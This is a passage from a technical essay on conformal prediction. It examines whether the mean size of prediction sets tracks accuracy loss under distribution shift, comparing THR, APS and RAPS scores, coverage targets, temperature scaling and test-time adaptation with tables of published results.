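| Contrast, severity 5 | 0.053 | 0.317 | 75.7% | 19.0% |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.512 | 1.206 | 23.6% | 25.2% |
| Snow, severity 5 | 0.262 | 1.002 | 34.9% | 38.9% |
| Elastic transform, severity 5 | 0.264 | 1.422 | 16.4% | 57.2% |

Under brightness changes, sets grow slightly as coverage slips, which is what the optimistic view predicts. Under contrast changes, sets are a little larger at severity 3 than on clean photographs, but at severity 5 three quarters of them are empty.

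Contrast is an extreme case of a common pattern. From severity 3 to severity 5, coverage fell for all 15 corruptions, and mean size fell for 13 of them. Mean size was above its clean value of 1.21 for 11 corruptions at severity 3, but for only three at severity 5 (brightness, elastic transform and JPEG compression). An alarm triggered by growth in set size could therefore go off when the damage is moderate and stop as it gets worse, which a team might easily mistake for a recovery.

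Motion blur at severity 3 would be the hardest case to detect by monitoring set size. Mean set size is 1.206, practically the same as on clean photographs, while coverage is 0.512. Nearly a quarter of the sets are empty, but growth in others offsets this almost exactly, and the non-empty sets average 1.58 labels.

The same model with the same threshold can lose most of its coverage through empty sets or through nonempty sets that miss the true label, depending on the type of corruption. *Predicted Class Correction* explains the corrupted results by saying that a threshold calibrated on clean images "abstains" on corrupted ones. That fits contrast at severity 5, where empty sets account for 75.7 of the 94.7 points of missing coverage. It does not fit elastic transform at severity 5, which warps the image. There, empty sets account for only 16.4 of 73.6 points, and 57% of all sets are nonempty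 but contain only wrong labels. Many of those sets must be small, since the mean set size is 1.42.

### Adapting the model to the new data

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled data it receives. A common form minimises entropy by making predictions for a batch of new inputs, then taking a gradient step that adjusts the model's parameters so that the predicted probabilities become more concentrated. Kasa and colleagues used a version called ETA (Efficient Test-time Adaptation), which leaves out inputs whose predictions resemble earlier ones and gives more weight to predictions with low entropy.

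Adaptation can both raise coverage and shrink the sets. Suppose τ is 0.15 and the model gives a blurred fox squirrel a probability of 0.14 for the right label and 0.086 for each of ten other animals, so the set is empty. If adaptation raises the right label to 0.60 and lowers the others to 0.04, the set contains only the fox squirrel. The foggy photograph from earlier had a set of three labels. Sharpening its probabilities from 0.48, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.09 to 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 removes two wrong labels and keeps the right one.

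The same step also sharpens wrong predictions. If the leading label is wrong and the true label is just above the cutoff, concentrating probability on the leading label pushes the true label out of the set and leaves a confident error.

Kasa and colleagues kept the calibrated threshold fixed and compared the original model with the ETA version. Each cell gives coverage, then mean set size.

| Test data | Original model | With ETA |
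|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.50, 3.4 | 0.62, 3.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.03, 3.4 | 0.05, 3.6 |
| Gradual shift | 0.59, 3.1 | 0.69, 2.9 |
| Sudden shift | 0.59, 2.8 | 0.67, 2.7 |
| RXRX1 (microscope images of cells) | 0.84, 81.8 | 0.87, 100 |

On ImageNet-R, coverage rose by 12 points while the average set contained about half a wrong label fewer. The largest coverage gain was on the contrast corruption at severity 5, from 0.09 to 0.63. But on RXRX1 the sets grew as coverage rose, and for ViT-B on ImageNet-R, ETA raised coverage only from 0.58 to 0.59, with the mean set size staying at 0.9.

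On ImageNet-R, coverage with ETA was still 28 points short of its target, although it improved as the sets shrank, which seems to favour monitoring by set size. Minimising entropy also trains the model to look more certain, which is close to what a set-size monitor measures. Concentrated probabilities tend to give small sets whether or not the predictions have improved. Kasa and colleagues make a similar point about ETA on the ImageNet-C corruptions, where sets were small even when coverage fell far short of its target.

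### Counting empty sets as well

Defenders of set size can reply that an alarm could also count empty sets, as the last section suggested. On clean photographs in *Predicted Class Correction*, coverage was 0.901, so at most 9.9% of the sets were empty. The empty share exceeded 9.9% in 28 of the 30 corrupted conditions. The exceptions were brightness and JPEG compression at severity 3, where coverage was 0.841 and 0.772. An alarm based on the empty share would have caught every condition in which coverage fell below 0.772, including motion blur, which the mean size misses.

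The team could also average the size over non-empty sets only. That average is 1.58 for motion blur at severity 3 and at most 1.34 on clean photographs, so the cancellation disappears. Neither this average nor the count of empty sets is available if the software adds the top label to every empty set, as some implementations do. On contrast at severity 5, adding those labels would raise the mean from 0.317 to about 1.07, which is unremarkable next to the clean value of 1.21.

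Counting empty sets works less well when the model is confidently wrong. Contrast at severity 3 and elastic transform at severity 5 leave nearly the same share of sets empty (17.1% and 16.4%), and their mean set sizes are also close (1.297 and 1.422), but coverage is 0.600 under contrast and 0.264 under elastic transform. Both conditions would trigger an alarm, but the alarm would give little indication that one is so much worse than the other.

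In the example of 100 photographs, the second check would not raise an alarm, because no set is empty before or after the shift. ViT-B on ImageNet-A may be a real case like this, since its mean set size changed by 0.01 while more than half of its sets missed the true label. We can't tell whether the second check would have helped there without a count of the empty sets, but it would not have if most of the misses were confident errors.

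## The case that set size only re-expresses the model's scores

On the third view, set size can't carry any information about a shift beyond what is in the model's scores. With a frozen threshold, the scores for an input determine which labels enter the set, and therefore its size. Two batches with the same scores have the same mean set size, even if the model is right on 90% of one and 40% of the other. Counting empty sets, or averaging over the non-empty ones, doesn't change this, because both use only the model's own probabilities.

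The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, is a general form of this argument. Under this inequality, a quantity computed from some data can't be more informative about an unknown than the data themselves. Here the model turns a photograph into probabilities, the threshold turns the probabilities into a set, and the team counts the labels in the set. Each step can lose information but can't add any. For a model with 1,000 classes, the count replaces 1,000 probabilities with one whole number. The argument also covers the randomised versions of APS and RAPS, because their random numbers are independent of the photograph.

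The threshold does depend on source labels, which can help put the cutoff in a useful place but contain no information about what happened after calibration. The argument no longer applies if a team updates the threshold with fresh labels, because set size then depends on those labels too.

Average confidence and mean set size therefore do not provide independent evidence. If both move in a worrying direction, they reflect the same change in the model's probabilities. The separate input check that AWS recommends can add information, because inputs can change without affecting the probabilities.

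### Two classes

With two classes and the THR score, we can work out exactly what information set size keeps from the model's scores. Suppose a model classifies bank transactions as fraudulent or legitimate. Let p be the probability it gives the more likely label, so p is at least 0.5 and the other label has probability 1 − p. As before, the set includes every label whose probability is at least τ.

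Suppose τ is at most 0.5. The top label always enters, because p ≥ 0.5 ≥ τ. The other label enters when 1 − p ≥ τ, which is the same as p ≤ 1 − τ. Averaging over a batch gives

mean set size = 1 + share of inputs with p ≤ 1 − τ.

If τ is above 0.5, a set holds at most one label, as the last section explained. It holds the top label when p ≥ τ and is empty otherwise, so

mean set size = share of inputs with p ≥ τ.

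When the model becomes less confident, prediction sets grow if τ is at most 0.5 and shrink if τ is above 0.5.

The source error rate determines which formula applies. With two classes and no ties, the model's guess is right exactly when the true label has a probability above 0.5. For τ to exceed 0.5, the calibration threshold must be below 0.5, so at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of the n calibration guesses must be right. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.10, at least 901 must be right, so τ is above 0.5 only if the model makes at most 99 errors. Apart from this small finite-sample correction, the sign changes where the source error rate crosses α.

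This means that improving a model can reverse how its set size responds to falling confidence. Suppose a team retrains a fraud model, raising its source accuracy from 88% to 92%, and keeps the 90% coverage target. The old model's sets grew when its confidence fell, but the new model's sets can hold at most one label, so an alarm for growth beyond one label would never go off.

Set size is also nearly useless as a monitor close to the crossover. If τ is 0.49, the second label enters only when p is between 0.50 and 0.51, and few inputs fall in that range. If τ is 0.51, only inputs in that same range get an empty set. Either way, the mean stays close to one. A target coverage that roughly matches the model's accuracy puts τ near the crossover, so mean set size hardly changes.

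### A worked example

For example, a fraud model might have 95% source accuracy and 1,000 labelled transactions for calibration. The table groups these transactions into bands by the probability of the top label, then does the same for 1,000 new transactions on which the model is less confident. Within each band, the model is correct equally often on both sets, up to rounding.

| Top probability | Source inputs | Of these correct | Shifted inputs | Of these correct |
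|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.62 | 50 | 29 | 150 | 87 |
| 0.62 to 0.70 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 67 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 60 | 50 | 150 | 125 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 860 | 851 | 600 | 594 |
| *Total* | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 873 |

Accuracy falls from 95.0% to 87.3%. With α = 0.10, the calibration threshold τ is the score in position 901. Exactly 901 correct guesses have a top probability of at least 0.70, so τ is 0.70. This is above 0.5, as expected for a model whose 5% error rate is below α. Mean set size is the share of inputs with a top probability of at least 0.70, which falls from 0.92 to 0.75.

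With α = 0.01, the threshold is the score in position 991. The 950 correct guesses have the lowest scores, followed by the 41 least confident wrong guesses. Exactly 41 wrong guesses have a top probability below 0.90, so the threshold is 0.90 and τ is 0.10. Mean set size is one plus the share of inputs whose top probability is at or below 0.90, and it rises from 1.14 to 1.40.

The same shift shrinks the 90% sets and enlarges the 99% sets. Coverage of the 90% sets drops from 90.1% to 71.9%, whereas coverage of the 99% sets rises from 99.1% to 99.4%. The 99% sets are the better monitor of accuracy here, even though their coverage does not reveal a problem.

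### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a direct way to estimate accuracy from confidence, called average thresholded confidence (ATC). The estimate is the share of unlabelled inputs whose confidence exceeds a cutoff t. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, give the rule for setting it: t is the value at which the share of source inputs above the cutoff equals the model's source accuracy. ATC can use various scores as its measure of confidence. With the top probability,

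ATC estimate = share of inputs with p > t.

In the fraud example, 950 of the 1,000 source transactions have a top probability above 0.62, so t is 0.62. After the shift, 850 of 1,000 are above 0.62, so ATC estimates 85% accuracy. The true accuracy is 87.3%.

Garg and colleagues also describe the cutoff as a classifier that labels every guess above t correct and every guess below t incorrect. On the source data, t is the point where the two kinds of mistake are equal in number. In the example, 29 correct guesses fall below 0.62 and 29 wrong ones fall above it, so the errors cancel. After the shift, 87 correct guesses fall below the cutoff and 64 wrong ones fall above it, so the estimate is 23 transactions too low. ATC is useful to the extent that the two kinds of mistake still cancel on the new data.

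With two classes, mean set size depends only on the share of inputs whose top probability exceeds a single cutoff. If A(t) is the share above t, and a class enters the set when its probability is at least τ, then mean set size is A(τ) when τ is above 0.5 and 2 − A(1 − τ) otherwise, ignoring inputs that fall exactly on a cutoff.

| Statistic | Cutoff on top probability | Source | After the shift |
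|---|---|---|---|
| ATC estimate | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Mean set size, 90% target | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mean set size, 99% target | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.40 |

The three rows evaluate the same distribution, that of top probability, at three different cutoffs. ATC sets its cutoff so that the share of examples above it equals accuracy on the source data, so its output is already an accuracy estimate. The conformal cutoff is set to meet a coverage target, so a monitoring team that wants an accuracy figure has to convert the result. How close ATC comes to the true accuracy under real shifts is an empirical question, but for a two-class model, mean set size adds no information beyond a count of examples above the right confidence cutoff.

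The same equivalence applies to an accuracy estimate that Lu and colleagues built from conformal sets. They average the probabilities of the labels in each THR set, then average the results over all inputs. The set holds one high-probability label when the model is confident and several labels with a lower average probability when it is uncertain, so large sets lower the estimate. Lu and colleagues point out that one version of their estimate equals average confidence when every set holds only the top label. This is nearly always the case for a two-class model whose target coverage is close to its accuracy.

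### Regression intervals

Conformal prediction also works for regression, in which the model predicts a number and the prediction set is an interval. Since regression has no top-1 accuracy, the corresponding question is whether wider intervals accompany larger errors. The simplest nonconformity score is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|, the distance between a candidate value y and the prediction f(x). If calibration on a temperature forecast gives a threshold of 3 °C, every interval is the forecast plus or minus 3 °C.

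Each interval is 6 °C wide, even in a heatwave or with a broken sensor. The argument from constants is strongest here because average width stays the same under any shift while the threshold is frozen, so a monitor based on width would show no change.

Scaled conformal prediction divides each residual by w(x), a positive estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. The interval is f(x) ± q·w(x), where q is the calibration threshold, so its width is 2q·w(x). Because q is fixed after calibration, average width is proportional to the average of w(x) and adds no information beyond it. If w(x) comes from a model trained on source data and stays low on unfamiliar inputs, the intervals stay narrow there too.

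*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related and more general limit of conformal p-values. A candidate's p-value is the share of calibration scores at least as large as its own score, counting the candidate itself, and the prediction set holds every candidate whose p-value exceeds α. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so the p-values on that list differ from one input to the next. In regression with residual scores, every possible p-value belongs to some candidate number, whatever the input. The collection of p-values is therefore identical for all inputs, and no summary of the p-values alone can tell an easy input from a hard one. Only the candidates' positions on the number line vary, and for scaled intervals the scale estimate determines how far they spread.

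### More than two classes

The two-class result doesn't carry over unchanged. Take τ = 0.15 and three photographs.

| Probabilities | Top probability | Labels in the THR set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, then 0.10 for each of five others | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |

The first two rows have the same top probability but different set sizes, so set size is not a function of the top probability. The last photograph has a higher top probability than the first and also a larger set, so set size does not always fall as confidence rises. The strong version of this view, that set size is a "monotone transform" of confidence, is therefore wrong for THR with more than two classes.

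We can still write the mean in terms of confidence counts, but there is one for each rank. Let A₁ be the share of inputs whose most probable label reaches τ, A₂ the share whose second most probable label does, and so on. Then

mean set size = A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + …

A₁ is the ATC statistic with cutoff τ, and it falls as top probabilities fall. Meanwhile, the other terms can rise as probability moves from the top label to other labels, then fall later. This produces the rise and collapse in set size seen on corrupted photographs. The two-class formulas are the special cases in which A₁ is always one or A₂ is always zero.

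With some scores, the strong version is nearly right even for many classes. SAPS, a relative of APS, uses only the top probability p₁ and the candidate label's rank. Without its random component, the version that Chau and colleagues tested gives the label at rank r ≥ 2 a score of p₁ + 0.2 × (r − 1). Set size then depends only on the top probability and never rises as that probability rises. If the calibration threshold is 1.15, a photograph with a top probability of 0.5 gets four labels and one with 0.9 gets two.

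For THR and APS, only the weaker claim holds, that set size contains no information beyond the full list of probabilities. This means that no frozen-threshold monitor can detect a fall in accuracy when the new data produce the same distribution of probabilities as the source data. It doesn't settle how set size compares with the summaries that teams use in practice.

### Why a poorer summary can be more useful

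The data processing inequality compares set size with the best possible use of all the probabilities, but that best use is unavailable in practice. Teams instead monitor average top probability or average entropy. Both also discard information, and the inequality does not imply that either is better than set size.

Set size discards some of the information in the model's scores, which can help if that information is noise. For example, a THR set ignores probability spread over many unlikely labels. This makes its size a worse stand-in for entropy, as discussed earlier, but it can also prevent false alarms. Suppose that after a change of camera a model still gives fox squirrel a probability of 0.90 and is right as often as before, but spreads the other 0.10 evenly over 500 labels instead of giving it all to grey squirrel. Entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.95 although accuracy is unchanged, while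 the THR set with τ = 0.15 still holds one label.

The calibration labels may also help. Average confidence treats a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 the same as a drop from 0.60 to 0.55, although the two may mean very different things for accuracy. Conformal prediction uses the true labels of the source data to set a cutoff, and only score changes that cross the cutoff affect set size. ATC has the same advantage, since it also uses source labels to set its cutoff. Some users can't use average confidence at all. For example, a hospital whose software lists possible diagnoses without probabilities can only count the diagnoses.

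Set size also loses useful detail. Chau and colleagues describe two inputs with the same set size at α = 0.05, although one has smaller p-values for every rival label and is plainly the clearer case.

### Set size against entropy and top probability

Chau and colleagues also compared these summaries on real classifiers. One of their tables gives the Pearson correlation, across individual inputs, between each summary and the model's errors (1 for an error, 0 for a correct guess). The calibration and evaluation inputs come from the same pool, so the table shows whether larger sets mark the inputs a model gets wrong when there is no shift, but not whether a batch average follows accuracy from one dataset to another.

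The most instructive results are for two ten-class problems, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The classifiers were right on 94.37% and 93.17% of the images, respectively. Each of ten random splits used 5,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for evaluation. The table below shows the correlation, with the AUROC in brackets. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct guess, with ties counting half, so 50% is no better than chance. The sets use THR, and empty sets count as zero.

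| Summary | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.484 (91.7%) | 0.402 (92.0%) |
| One minus top probability | 0.442 (91.7%) | 0.353 (90.8%) |
| Set size, 99% target | 0.446 (88.7%) | 0.484 (88.5%) |
| Set size, 95% target | 0.201 (56.3%) | 0.383 (64.9%) |
| Set size, 90% target | −0.453 (23.6%) | −0.422 (30.2%) |

The bottom row shows the change of sign from the two-class derivation. Both classifiers have error rates below 10%, and every 90% set held one label or none. With ten classes, an error rate below α no longer guarantees sets this small, because a correct guess can have a probability under 0.5, but it happened on both datasets. The model tends to have low confidence on inputs it gets wrong, so those inputs tend to get the empty sets, and smaller sets go with more errors. If the top label were added to each empty set, every set would hold exactly one label, and set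 size would carry no information about errors.

The 95% row fits the other prediction, that set size is least informative when α is close to the source error rate. The CIFAR-10 model's error rate is 5.6%, just over the 5% that the target allows, and its set size is barely better than chance at finding errors. The same weakness appears at the 90% target on a third dataset, the object photographs of Caltech-101. The error rate there is 11.6%, and the AUROC is 57.8% for 90% sets but 78.1% for 99% sets.

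The 99% row is weak support for the reply that a cruder summary can do better. On Fashion-MNIST its correlation of 0.484 is higher than those of entropy and top probability, but its AUROC is lower than theirs. Pearson correlation, unlike AUROC, depends on a summary's shape as well as its ranking of the inputs. Because errors are rare here, it favors a summary that is nearly constant on most inputs and much higher on a few, as set size is. Chau and colleagues demonstrate this with the second-largest probability. Converting it to a conformal p-value adds no information about which inputs are wrong, since the conversion can create ties but can't reverse the order of any two inputs. Yet it raised the correlation on Fashion-MNIST from 0.345 to 0.523, while the AUROC stayed at about 92%.

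The better evidence for the reply comes from problems with more classes. THR set size at its best target had a higher AUROC than entropy in two of seven combinations of dataset and model. It reached 78.1% against 73.0% for entropy on Caltech-101, and 82.7% against 80.2% on ImageNet-V2 with a ResNetv2-50 model. Set size did better in these two cases even though it is only a count, while entropy uses every probability. The top probability had a higher AUROC than set size in all seven combinations.

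In a separate experiment, the same team did introduce shift. They calibrated the CIFAR-10 classifier on clean images, then measured how well each summary separates shifted images from clean ones. CIFAR-10.1 contains new images of the same ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities. The other datasets, such as the house numbers in SVHN, differ more from CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROC percentages.

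| Shifted images | Entropy | One minus top probability | Set size, 99% target | Set size, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 59.90 | 59.89 | 57.36 | 46.57 |
| CIFAR-10-C, average | 68.63 | 68.55 | 65.31 | 41.38 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.30 | 85.03 | 83.12 | 28.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.74 | 85.51 | 82.80 | 29.62 |
| SVHN | 92.65 | 92.08 | 92.12 | 19.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.83 | 94.08 | 95.43 | 17.15 |

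The 90% sets score below 50% in every row because shifted images get more empty sets than clean ones. Someone who knew this could treat smaller sets as a sign of shift and reach 82.85% on Fashion-MNIST. That is still well below the result for top probability, because these sets show only whether the top probability reached τ. The 99% sets beat entropy only on Fashion-MNIST and are about three points behind it on the corruptions. The corruption results are less certain because the test images could include corrupted copies of some calibration images. Detecting a shifted image is also easier to define than detecting lost accuracy, because a shifted image may still get the right label.

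To address this, Chau and colleagues stop relying on a single target. One of their summaries averages the logarithm of set size over all error levels, after adding the top label to any empty set. With THR, it beat entropy and every single-target set size on all six benchmarks, though its lead over entropy on the corruptions was only 0.3 points. It is computed from the same probabilities, so its advantage comes from using more of the information in them. The advantage also depends on the score. With the APS, RAPS and SAPS settings they tried, one minus the top probability was better at finding errors than any of their summaries in all seven combinations.

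## How the score, the target coverage and the threshold change the result

Most of the results so far come from THR sets with a 90% target and a frozen threshold. Changing just one of the score, the target or the threshold can make mean set size rise under a shift instead of fall, even with the same model and photographs. Some of the disagreement about set size therefore comes from how people build the sets.

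### APS and RAPS on the same shifted data

With THR, ViT-B's mean set size stayed between 0.95 and 1.22 on every shifted dataset, which is too narrow a range for a useful alarm. Kasa and Taylor also calibrated APS and RAPS for the same model and kept those thresholds fixed too. Each cell shows the mean set size, with coverage in brackets.

| Test data | Accuracy | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 84.6% | 4.64 (0.900) | 1.54 (0.899) |
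| ImageNet-W | 79.3% | 9.01 (0.912) | 1.87 (0.888) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 79.3% | 8.26 (0.899) | 1.78 (0.878) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.0% | 9.10 (0.877) | 1.89 (0.843) |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 67.4% | 34.06 (0.912) | 2.65 (0.817) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 66.6% | 27.10 (0.894) | 2.56 (0.801) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 65.1% | 82.53 (0.913) | 3.20 (0.794) |
| ImageNet-R | 56.8% | 27.47 (0.836) | 3.20 (0.679) |
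| ImageNet-A | 43.1% | 16.39 (0.803) | 3.13 (0.636) |

Both mean set sizes rise on all eight shifted datasets. Under contrast corruption, the mean APS set is about 18 times as large as on the source data, which keeps coverage above its target even though accuracy drops by almost 20 points. But APS set size is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. ViT-B's accuracy is 43% on ImageNet-A and 65% under contrast corruption, yet its APS sets are a fifth as large on ImageNet-A.

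RAPS set size follows accuracy more closely, then levels off at just over three labels because RAPS penalizes low-ranked labels. For transformers, Kasa and Taylor used λ = 0.1 and k = 2, which gives the label at rank 12 a penalty of 1.0. With a calibration threshold of 0.96, as in the squirrel example, no set could hold more than 11 labels, however flat the probabilities.

Results for the other models also depend on the score. THR sets grew in all 16 ResNet comparisons and 23 of the 32 transformer comparisons, while RAPS sets grew in 8 of the 16 ResNet comparisons and all 32 transformer comparisons. For ResNet-50, the mean RAPS set size fell from 3.78 on source data to 2.25 on ImageNet-V2, while the mean APS set size grew from 9.06 to 15.80.

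That fall is hard to explain, because an APS or RAPS set with a fixed threshold can only grow or stay the same if a model's probabilities flatten so that every running total is lower. Kasa and Taylor used a much weaker penalty for ResNets (λ = 0.01 and k = 5), which may partly explain the contrast between the two families.

APS sets grew in 46 of the 48 comparisons. Both exceptions were for DeiT-S, whose mean APS set size fell from 90.53 on source data to 73.53 on ImageNet-R and 69.38 on ImageNet-A, while its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 46.0% and 26.0%. Both datasets cover only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and researchers often restrict the model to those 200 labels. If Kasa and Taylor did so, having fewer possible labels could by itself have shrunk the sets.

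The table below gives the rank correlation between mean set size and accuracy loss over the eight shifted datasets, calculated from Kasa and Taylor's published means. A correlation of 1 means that the datasets fall in the same order on both measures, from largest to smallest.

| Model | THR | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| DeiT-S | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.95 |
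| DeiT-B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| ViT-S | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B | −0.72 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

RAPS set sizes rank the datasets by accuracy loss better than the other scores' do for every model. But with eight datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only three of the RAPS correlations do. Good ranking also doesn't guarantee a working alarm. ResNet-50's RAPS sets rank the datasets better than its THR sets do, but on five of the eight datasets they are smaller than on source data, so an alarm triggered by larger sets would miss all five.

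### What long tails do to APS

A classifier with 1,000 labels rarely gives any of them a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it gives a photograph 0.90 for fox squirrel and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over the remaining 999 labels, about 0.0001 each. APS adds labels from most to least probable as long as their total stays within the threshold, so the set holds 600 labels at a threshold of 0.96 and 500 at 0.95. If grey squirrel had the whole 0.10 instead, the set would hold only fox squirrel at either threshold, because adding grey squirrel would take the total to 1.00.

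The THR set with τ = 0.15 contains one label in all of these cases, and the RAPS set (λ = 0.1, k = 2, threshold 0.96) contains two when the tail is long. APS set size therefore depends heavily on how a model distributes its last few percent of probability, which has little to do with whether its top prediction is correct.

Fillioux and colleagues found that two models with nearly equal accuracy on unshifted ImageNet had similar mean set sizes with the THR score but very different ones with APS. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels classified 76.08% of the photographs correctly, and MetaCLIP, trained on images paired with text, classified 75.80% correctly. Their mean set sizes were 2.36 and 2.39 with THR, but 38.75 and 9.43 with APS. Most of the vision transformer's extra labels with APS came from a large group of photographs, not from a few outliers.

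APS results under shift are more mixed for their three foundation models than for Kasa and Taylor's networks. Each cell gives the mean set size, with coverage in brackets.

| Test data | DINOv2-B, APS | DINOv2-B, RAPS | VICReg, APS | VICReg, RAPS | CLIP, APS | CLIP, RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7.50 (0.900) | 1.67 (0.900) | 13.49 (0.900) | 3.89 (0.900) | 9.50 (0.901) | 3.73 (0.900) |
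| ImageNet-V2 | 9.47 (0.892) | 1.74 (0.881) | 12.54 (0.871) | 3.89 (0.870) | 6.79 (0.864) | 3.58 (0.882) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 10.90 (0.904) | 1.91 (0.893) | 21.98 (0.879) | 4.51 (0.830) | 12.98 (0.900) | 3.99 (0.878) |
| ImageNet-R | 7.49 (0.910) | 1.94 (0.879) | 27.36 (0.897) | 5.65 (0.742) | 11.93 (0.930) | 4.13 (0.890) |
| ImageNet-A | 25.30 (0.897) | 3.55 (0.734) | 59.83 (0.879) | 7.82 (0.511) | 39.42 (0.912) | 6.45 (0.624) |

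On ImageNet-A, the APS sets of all three models were 3 to 4.5 times their source size, and coverage stayed close to 90%. On ImageNet-V2, the mildest shift, the APS sets of VICReg and CLIP shrank. CLIP's average set size fell from 9.50 labels to 6.79 while its coverage fell by almost four percentage points, so an alarm triggered by growth in set size would not have detected the drop in coverage.

RAPS sets grew in ten of the twelve shifted cells, including three of the four for VICReg, a convolutional network like the ResNets. Fillioux and colleagues used the stronger penalty throughout, so this growth makes it a little more likely that Kasa and Taylor's weak ResNet settings caused the shrinkage.

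### Target coverage

Raising the target coverage lowers the THR cutoff τ. The table shows how many labels the THR sets contain for the two squirrel photographs from earlier. Their label probabilities are 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 in clear weather and 0.48, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.09 in fog.

| Cutoff τ | Clear photograph | Foggy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 4 |
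| 0.02 | 3 | 4 |

The change from clear to foggy weather can shrink the set, leave it unchanged or enlarge it, depending only on the cutoff. The change of sign with two classes is a special case of this. Set size also becomes less sensitive to the shift at very low cutoffs. At τ = 0.02, the clear photograph's set already includes unlikely animals, and there are no more for the foggy photograph's set to add.

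Kasa and Taylor's results on ImageNet-V2 fit this pattern. At a 90% target, ResNet-50's mean THR set size rose by 20%. At a 99% target, it rose by 58% for the ResNet-50 they used as the baseline in their conformal training comparison. Accuracy dropped by 12 or 13 points in both cases. The target wasn't the only difference between the two cases, because they retrained the second network's final layer, but the difference in growth is large.

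The effect of the shift also shows up less in coverage at the higher target, where coverage fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, compared with a fall from 0.90 to 0.81 at the lower target.

A monitoring team might therefore calibrate a second threshold at 99% only for the alarm and keep showing users the 90% sets. The 99% threshold is noisier, however. With 1,000 calibration examples it is the 991st smallest score, and only nine scores lie above it, so a handful of mislabelled or unusual calibration photographs could shift the baseline.

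### Temperature

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits, the raw outputs that the softmax function turns into probabilities, by a constant T. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too.

The effect of temperature on set size depends on whether the team recalibrates the threshold after the temperature changes. For the clear squirrel photograph, setting T = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. If the threshold stays at τ = 0.15, the set grows from one label to two, although the photograph is the same. A software update that changes the temperature but not the threshold would look like a distribution shift.

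Recalibration barely changes THR sets, and with two classes it doesn't change them at all. If d is the logit of a label minus the logit of the other label, the label's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), which rises with d for every T. Changing T therefore never changes the order of the scores, so the same calibration example sets the threshold and every set keeps the same labels.

With 1,000 classes, changing the temperature can change the order of scores across photographs, but it still has little effect on THR. Fillioux and colleagues tried 14 temperatures between 0.85 and 2, chose T = 1.1 as typically well calibrated, and recalibrated all three scores on unshifted ImageNet. Across 17 models, the mean THR set size changed by at most 0.05 labels. APS sets grew for every model, for example from 7.50 to 10.46 labels for DINOv2-B and from 9.50 to 11.11 for CLIP, because a flatter distribution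 has a heavier tail. RAPS sets grew for some models and shrank for others.

For DINOv2-B, this small temperature change enlarged the APS sets more than the real shift to ImageNet-V2 did (10.46 labels versus 9.47). Comparing APS sizes before and after a recalibration is therefore risky, even when the team has followed the procedure.

Other ways of correcting a model's confidence can change set size far more. Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins by probability and replaces each probability with the fraction of predictions in its bin that were correct. When Fillioux and colleagues used 100 bins, the mean THR set size rose from 1.36 to 27.33 for DINOv2-B and from 3.03 to 148.29 for CLIP, again on unshifted data. The likely reason is that hundreds of improbable labels share a bin, get the same value and enter the set together.

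### Always including the top label

If the software adds the top label to every empty set, the effect on the THR mean is simple:

new mean size = old mean size + share of empty sets.

This rule, which adds the top label to empty sets, can make set size a better or worse warning of shift. In the *Predicted Class Correction* experiments, motion blur at severity 3 left the mean size almost unchanged, but the rule raises it to 1.44. The clean mean would also rise, but to no more than 1.31, so the shift becomes visible. Under snow at severity 5, the rule raises the mean from 1.002 to 1.35, which turns a fall relative to clean data into a slight rise. But under contrast at severity 5, the rule hides the near-total loss of coverage by filling the empty sets that revealed it.

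APS behaves the opposite way, because its empty sets occur for the most confident predictions. If the threshold is 0.96 and a shift lowers a photograph's top probability from 0.98 to 0.94, the photograph's set grows from no labels to at least one. If the top label is always included, the set already has one label before the shift, so it grows less.

The APS variant that Angelopoulos and Bates use to avoid empty sets adds one label to every set that isn't already full. As a result, average set size grows by the same number of labels under shift, but by a smaller percentage.

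These effects follow from the definitions. How much they matter in practice depends on how many sets are empty, and most of the papers discussed so far do not report that number.

### Thresholds that fresh labels reset

If a frozen threshold gives too little coverage on new data, a team with some labels from that data can raise the threshold. Each resulting set contains the old set for the same input, so raising the threshold increases mean size by at least as much as it increases coverage.

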